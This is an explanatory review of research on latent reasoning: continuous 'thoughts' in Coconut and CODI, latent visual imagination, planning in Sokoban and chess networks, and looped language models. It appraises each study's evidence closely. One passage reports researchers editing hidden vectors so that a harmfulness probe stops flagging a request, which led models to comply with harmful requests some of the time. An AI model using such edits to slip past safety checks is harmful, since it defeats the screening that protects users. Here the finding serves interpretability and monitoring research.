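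The effect also varied between thoughts, and several models were most sensitive to losing a middle one. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and stronger base models' answers changed less. In the Llama version of CODI, replacing thoughts with average vectors or adding noise gave similar patterns across the six positions, so the patterns don't seem to depend on using zeros.

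Li and colleagues also zeroed one thought at a time and measured how much the output changed when the model stopped at each later thought. For comparison, they divided written solutions into up to six steps and edited the hidden vector at the end of each step.

In the written maths solutions, at least 60% of the influence of earlier steps on later ones was between neighbouring steps, so the steps formed something close to a chain. An even spread would put a third of the influence there, since six steps form 15 pairs and five of them are neighbours. For the latent thoughts, the share between neighbours was much smaller than in the written solutions. In Coconut, the strongest link often ran from an early thought to the last one.

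This doesn't prove that the early thought affects the answer directly. The model recomputes the intervening thoughts after the edit, so the change could pass through each of them and reach the answer only through the last one. To test for a direct effect, researchers would have to change the early thought while holding the intervening ones at their original values.

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tested when the model settles on an answer. They used yes-or-no questions to which it gave both answers when sampled repeatedly. After each thought, they recorded the probability of the less likely answer, which is near 0.5 when the model is undecided and near 0 when it strongly favours one answer. This probability was low from the first thought on when the model scored the answers in its usual format, so its output already favoured one answer. When they read the thoughts with a probe instead,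 the probability stayed higher and dropped only at the last thought.

Some researchers conclude that the output leans towards an answer before the underlying representation settles. The probe they used may also have been unable to read the earlier thoughts. A probe with no information would give each answer a probability of 0.5, which gives the highest possible score, so a high score doesn't show that the model is still considering both answers.

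### Reasoning steps or placeholders?

Two studies of larger models reach opposite conclusions about what the thoughts contain. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) study Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and describe the thoughts as compressed reasoning steps that researchers can steer.

Chang and colleagues averaged the thoughts that roughly corresponded to each written step and trained a linear map to predict the model's hidden vector at the end of that step. The predictions' cosine similarity to the target was 0.61 higher than that of the thoughts themselves. But hidden vectors often have a large part in common, so a map that always returned the average target, regardless of the thoughts, might also do well. The researchers report no such control. In a separate test with the logit lens, the top token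 matched the written step 38% of the time.

They also call the early thoughts "causal hubs". Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers, and keeping just the first reduced this to 8.7%, so the first thought has some effect, but a small one.

Edits to an early thought had more effect. Turning it towards a vector from a similar solved problem changed 21.5% of answers. Moving it in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%. The second edit uses the correct answer to choose its direction, so it shows that later computation responds to the vector but gives little evidence about what the vector held before. A comparison with equally large edits in random directions would have helped to separate sensitivity to the vector from information it already held.

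Chang and colleagues then used such edits to improve the models, raising accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points across their tests. On school maths, 1.8 points is about 24 of 1,319 questions. The scores they list for choosing the edit strength are identical to their final scores for the same model, which suggests they may have tuned the edits on the test questions.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude instead that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders that hide shortcuts. They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters on PrOntoQA, the easier of the two logic tasks that Coconut models can usually solve without their thoughts. They then swapped thoughts between questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which changed 8–23% of answers and moved accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Swapping written reasoning changed 53–75% of answers and lowered accuracy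 by 19–50 points.

The gap is large, but reasoning copied from another question may explicitly support a different option, which makes it a much stronger intervention. The exam also relies heavily on knowledge, and the models had learned to use latent thoughts only on logic puzzles. The result is good evidence that the thoughts contributed little on this exam, but it does not show how much they would contribute on arithmetic.

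In another test, Zhang and colleagues edited hidden vectors so that a probe no longer classified a request as harmful, then checked whether the model complied with it. With Llama 3 8B, this worked in 50% of cases when they edited written reasoning and in 5% when they edited latent thoughts. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 11.9% and 9.6%. This test is less relevant than the exchange because a thought could matter for reasoning without representing whether a request is harmful.

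The measured effects in the two studies are closer than their conclusions:

| Intervention | Tested on | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero one thought, Li and colleagues | School maths | Roughly 10–20% in several models |
| Zero one thought, Li and colleagues | Everyday knowledge | Mostly under 10% |
| Remove all thoughts, Chang and colleagues | Not specified | 10.7% |
| Insert another problem's thoughts, Chang and colleagues | Not specified | 2.5% |
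| Insert another question's thoughts, Zhang and colleagues | Exam questions | 8–23% |

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, replacing the thoughts with those from another problem changed fewer answers than removing them. Having some thoughts present therefore seems to matter more than whether they belong to the problem, which fits the idea that they act as placeholders. Chang and colleagues instead emphasise that the exchange shifted the output towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, but this is about what chance would produce if the figure counts only the direction of the shift.

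The finding that edits can steer the model is compatible with this, because later layers may respond strongly to a vector in which the model normally stores little about the problem. These results also leave open the possibility that other models store real partial results in their latent thoughts, as Cywinski and colleagues found in CODI. Their test compares inserting thoughts that have matching intermediate values with inserting thoughts that have different ones. On the larger models, this test would be more informative than exchanging thoughts at random.

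The claim about shortcuts has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on exam questions where the right answer was option C 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after balanced training. They also trained it on questions that came with a passage about the right answer. When the passage was about a wrong answer instead, accuracy fell almost to zero.

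These models clearly learned shortcuts, but the study includes no model trained on the same biased data with written reasoning or direct answers. Errors caused by the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% from the second round on, when latent thoughts were introduced. By then the model had also trained longer on the biased data, so the latent thoughts may not have caused the increase. Zhang and colleagues call their explanation of why Coconut relies on shortcuts largely speculative.

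### Latent thoughts about images

Some vision-language models use latent thoughts as a form of visual imagination. During training, the model learns to produce vectors that match the encoding of a helpful extra image, such as an enlarged part of the original. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with causal mediation analysis, which treats the thoughts as a link between the input and the answer. If they are, changing the input should change the thoughts, and changing the thoughts should change the answer.

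The latent thoughts varied little with the input and had little effect on the answers. Across different images and questions, the thoughts of three models were very similar, and they usually became more similar from one thought to the next. Replacing every thought in a model called Monet with the same fixed vector raised accuracy by 0.5% on one benchmark and lowered it by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. Another test used 30 questions about the image regions that the thoughts should have represented. Monet answered 23 correctly when given the original image, but when given only the thoughts, it did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question.

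Li, Chen and colleagues then replaced the extra images in Monet's training data with written descriptions. On V*, a test of finding small details, their model scored 85.9%, while Monet scored 79.6% when trained on the same 17,000 examples. Training with a single placeholder token instead of each description gave 82.7%, so about half of the advantage over Monet on this test did not come from the descriptions. On another benchmark, HR-Bench-4K, both versions scored 74.1%.

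In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested whether the thoughts were too poor to be useful. They gave four models the correct vectors, computed from the extra images, but accuracy hardly improved. They suspected that the models had learned to ignore the thoughts because an enlarged part of an image adds little information beyond the image itself.

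To check, they made puzzles with Tetris-like shapes. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation and has to choose which of four options shows another shape after the same rotation. The extra image demonstrates the rotation, which is hard to work out from the original picture. They trained one of the models, LanteRn, on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested it on 400 others.

| Thoughts supplied to the model | Accuracy |
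|---|---|
| Correct vectors | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| Vectors from another puzzle | 30% |
| Random noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |

Guessing would give 25%, and a version trained with pause tokens instead of thoughts scored 34%. The model clearly used the correct vectors, but the vectors it generated itself helped no more than pause tokens. It received the correct vectors as input during training, but in normal use it has to generate them. The generated vectors were almost identical across puzzles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so they could contain little information about which rotation to apply.

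## Networks that refine a hidden state repeatedly

A network can lengthen its computation by adding latent thoughts as extra positions in the sequence. It can also revise its hidden state by running the same layers over it several times before producing an output. The clearest evidence that networks use such a state comes from game-playing agents, where the intermediate value is a plan that researchers can compare with the agent's later actions.

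### A plan for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. Its three layers each keep 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the agent runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

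The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it wouldn't. A second set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The labels came from what the agent later did. The probes were far more accurate than similar probes trained on the raw board, so the probes weren't computing the plan. Adding the neighbouring squares to their input hardly improved accuracy, which suggests that the agent stores its plan square by square.

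Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan that the probes recovered matched the agent's later moves more and more closely. Extra time also helps the agent solve more levels, which suggests that it was not just becoming committed to a poor plan. This benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the plans that the probes could read.

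To test whether the agent follows the plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. The table shows how often it solved the level by the long route.

| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
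|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's directions worked consistently, but the effects of the random edits varied widely. Their standard deviations were above 30 points for the agent's route, so their averages are rough.

### Readable plans and plans that drive behaviour

These levels were simple and handmade. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent of the same design on hard levels that a greedy player can't solve. It compared how well each probe predicted the future with how often editing the probe's reading changed the agent's action to match. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms. In the last column, an edit counts as successful if any alternative worked without immediately trapping a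 box.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted it fairly well, but editing along the probe's direction had almost no effect. The box directions seem to be the plan that affects the agent's behavior. Even when the researchers edited these to force a worse plan on the agent, it usually formed a better plan and followed it once they stopped editing.

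The agent also sometimes gets more time to plan by walking in circles early in a level, although every step loses it points. Its plan improved by 0.96 points of F1 per step while it circled, compared with 0.60 at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared and its success rate rose by 4.7%. The gain in success rate shrank slightly for waits longer than 16 steps.

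In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan without using probes. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in one layer, viewed across the whole board. A path channel might, for example, be active on every square from which a box will move right.

To remove a channel's memory, they set its previous value to zero and recomputed the channel from the current board. This keeps the activations closer to normal than zeroing them would. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

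Directly editing the agent-movement channels changed the agent's action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits using the earlier probe. The probe had evidently put weight on channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the behaviour.

The plan grows through the weights between path channels. If a square is marked "right", these weights extend the mark to the next square along. The agent builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. Strengthening the extension weights by a factor of 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. The main features also appeared in four other trained networks.

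### Looking ahead in chess

A network doesn't need repeated layers to form a plan. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, uses a transformer with 15 different layers and one token position per square. The engine normally combines this network with an external search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of first move.

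The researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square and layer at a time. They picked alterations that changed the strong network's move but hardly affected the weaker one, so that the test would target more than simple rules of thumb. At layer 10, patching the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares without an obvious role reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

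One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight linking those squares to zero had a large effect in over 10% of puzzles, and more effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. These results all come from hard positions with a single best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this depends heavily on the position.

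A network can look ahead successfully and still choose a poor move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer already favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. The patching, ablation and probing results were similar to those on solved puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working, but later layers had shifted towards safer moves. Steering the network away from this preference recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. An intermediate result can thus be correct and affect the output, yet be outweighed by something else the network has learned.

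Language-model studies rarely have evidence this complete. In these games, the intermediate value has a precise meaning that researchers can check against later moves. In Sokoban, they can predict a whole route from an edit, rather than one word, and trace the plan's growth to particular weights. Extra computation also improves both the plan and the result. The evidence is more complete partly because each square has its own place in the network, so researchers know where to look. It doesn't show whether planning beats other ways of playing, which would require a comparison with an equally well-trained agent that can't form plans.

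### What loops add to a language model

Looped language models apply the same idea to text. In Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, the model is called Huginn and has 3.5 billion parameters. It computes

e = P(text)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

output = C(sᵣ)

P and C are ordinary stacks of two layers each, and R is a block of four layers that runs r times. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The model receives e again in every loop, so the question stays available throughout. During training, r varied at random around an average of about 32. The random starting state encourages the model to reach the same final state wherever it begins.

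| Loops | Science facts (SciQ) | Harder science (ARC Challenge) | Sentence endings (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.8% | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 32.5% | 45.1% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 34.4% | 48.7% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 38.2% | 65.2% |

On school maths, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to between 35% and 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly answers were marked. The zero is misleading because the model was rarely trained to answer after one loop. The maths prompts also included worked solutions as examples, so the model may have written some of its partial results in its output.

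A fairer comparison is with a twin that Geiping and colleagues trained on the same data with only one pass through R. After 180 billion tokens, the twin scored about 2% on school maths and the looped model scored 9–10%. The other scores don't clearly support their description of the advantage as especially large on harder tasks, since looping added 7.4 points on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, and 2.2 on ARC Challenge. The twin has as many parameters but does far less computation, so the comparison can't show whether partial results are responsible for the gain.

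The Ouro models are smaller but had much more training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight loops, but training became unstable and they cut the number to four. After each loop, a small gate gives the probability λ of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by loop n is

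1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and the model stops once this reaches a chosen threshold. If λ is 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the total is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 ends the computation after two loops.

With four loops, the smaller Ouro scored 82.4% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3-4B, a model almost three times its size. On the MMLU exam, which relies more on knowledge, Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen scored 73.2%. The models had different training data, and Ouro's later training stages included a lot of maths and worked solutions, so looping alone can't explain its lead in maths.

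Zhu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments, which are more informative. Looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly two bits per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. This fits the earlier finding that sharing weights between upper and lower layers helps a transformer answer two-hop questions, because looping also shares weights across layers.

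### Partial results or repeated revision?

Given (2 + 3) × 4, a looped model might hold 5 after one loop and 20 after the next. It might instead start with a rough answer and correct it, say from 18 to 21 to 20. In both cases, accuracy would rise with the number of loops.

In 2025, researchers tested whether Huginn reaches an intermediate answer before the final one. They read each layer in the loop with the logit lens and a second lens, and tracked how highly each answer ranked. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, with no clear period in which the intermediate answer came first. However, the readings jumped sharply from one layer to the next and depended on the lens, so the researchers may have missed partial results in another form.

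Later work suggests why the readings jump. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many looped models each layer in the loop approaches its own fixed point, a state that further loops don't change. The hidden state then passes through the same sequence of states in every loop, and neighbouring layers can hold very different vectors even when those vectors no longer change between loops. Each loop also tends to go through the same stages as the layers of an ordinary model. This looks more like repeated revision than one step of a calculation per loop, though a model could still complete some ordered steps before reaching these fixed points.

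*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tracked eight models loop by loop. Their next-token predictions had mostly settled by the first or second loop, although Huginn's settled more gradually, and the pattern was the same for harder problems. Huginn's stopping times also fit poorly with the idea that each loop performs one calculation. When Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn as soon as its predictions barely changed, it ran for an average of 3.5 more loops per token on moral scenarios than on high-school maths.

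Early settling also weakens a claim about Ouro. Zhu and colleagues report that its successive hidden states agree with its final answers more closely than written reasoning does, and they take this as a sign that the states cause the answers. But agreement would be high in any model that reached its answer in the first loop and then kept it.

A better test would be to replace Huginn's state during (2 + 3) × 4 with its state from (1 + 6) × 2 and see whether it answers 28. However, Huginn reads the question again in every loop and has learned to recover from a random starting state, so later loops might restore the original sum, 5. An unchanged answer would then be poor evidence that the model doesn't use the sum. The Sokoban agent recovered in a similar way when researchers stopped editing its plan. Researchers should therefore repeat the edit in every loop, or try it at several loops and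 find where it stops working.

### More loops than in training

Running a model for more loops improves its answers only up to a point, which depends on the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, Huginn's accuracy on ARC Challenge levelled off after 8–12 loops. With one example it levelled off after about 20 loops, and with 25–50 examples after about 32. The extra loops seem to help Huginn use information in the prompt.

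Huginn's best reported result on school maths, 47.2%, used 64 loops, twice the training average. But that version also averaged the weights from 75 checkpoints, so the extra loops may not explain the gain. The number of loops also varied during training and was occasionally unusually high. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) uses the term "elastic depth" for models trained over a range of loop counts and then run at any number within that range. This is a more modest aim than running them beyond the range.

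Some of the models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* performed best with no more loops than they were trained with. But Ouro's harmfulness on a safety test kept falling when it ran for more loops than in training. Extra loops can evidently improve one behaviour without improving the model's reasoning.

### Carrying a state from one token to the next

In the designs above, the revised state serves mainly to produce the next token. Two designs from late 2026 also carry hidden states forward through the text. ByteDance's *Recycler* (2026), released in October, feeds the previous token's hidden state into the next step through a small adapter. Unlike Coconut, it keeps the written token as an input too. ByteDance reports that the design outperforms models with two to three times as many parameters, especially in reasoning and maths. The gains are larger when the adapter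 is added early in training.

*Latent Lattice Language Models* (Duggal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with a design that gives every layer its own state, which persists from token to token. These states influence attention, the feed-forward computation and what the model writes to its cache. After training on 20 billion tokens, a model with 406 million parameters reached a perplexity of 14.40, compared with 15.41 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so this probability was about 6.9%, compared with 6.5% for the ordinary transformer.

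Matching the number of parameters rules out the explanation that the model simply has more weights, but it doesn't show what the carried state contains. The state might hold a partial result, or it might hold the topic, the style or a guess about the next few words, all of which help to predict ordinary text. It might also just make information easier to move around the network. Duggal and colleagues' results show some sign of this. When both models also had two known improvements to the residual stream, the lattice lowered perplexity from 14.22 to 13.61, a proportional gain about a third smaller than without them.

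Higher accuracy on maths would be only slightly more specific evidence, since a model that predicts text better will usually do better on maths too. A useful control would be to train the same architecture with a fixed vector in place of the carried state, similar to the pause-as-thought control for Coconut. In the trained model, we could make the swap suggested for Huginn, but only in the carried state just after the bracket. If the answer stayed at 20, we would then swap the stored keys and values too, because the model might be reading the sum or the original digits from them.
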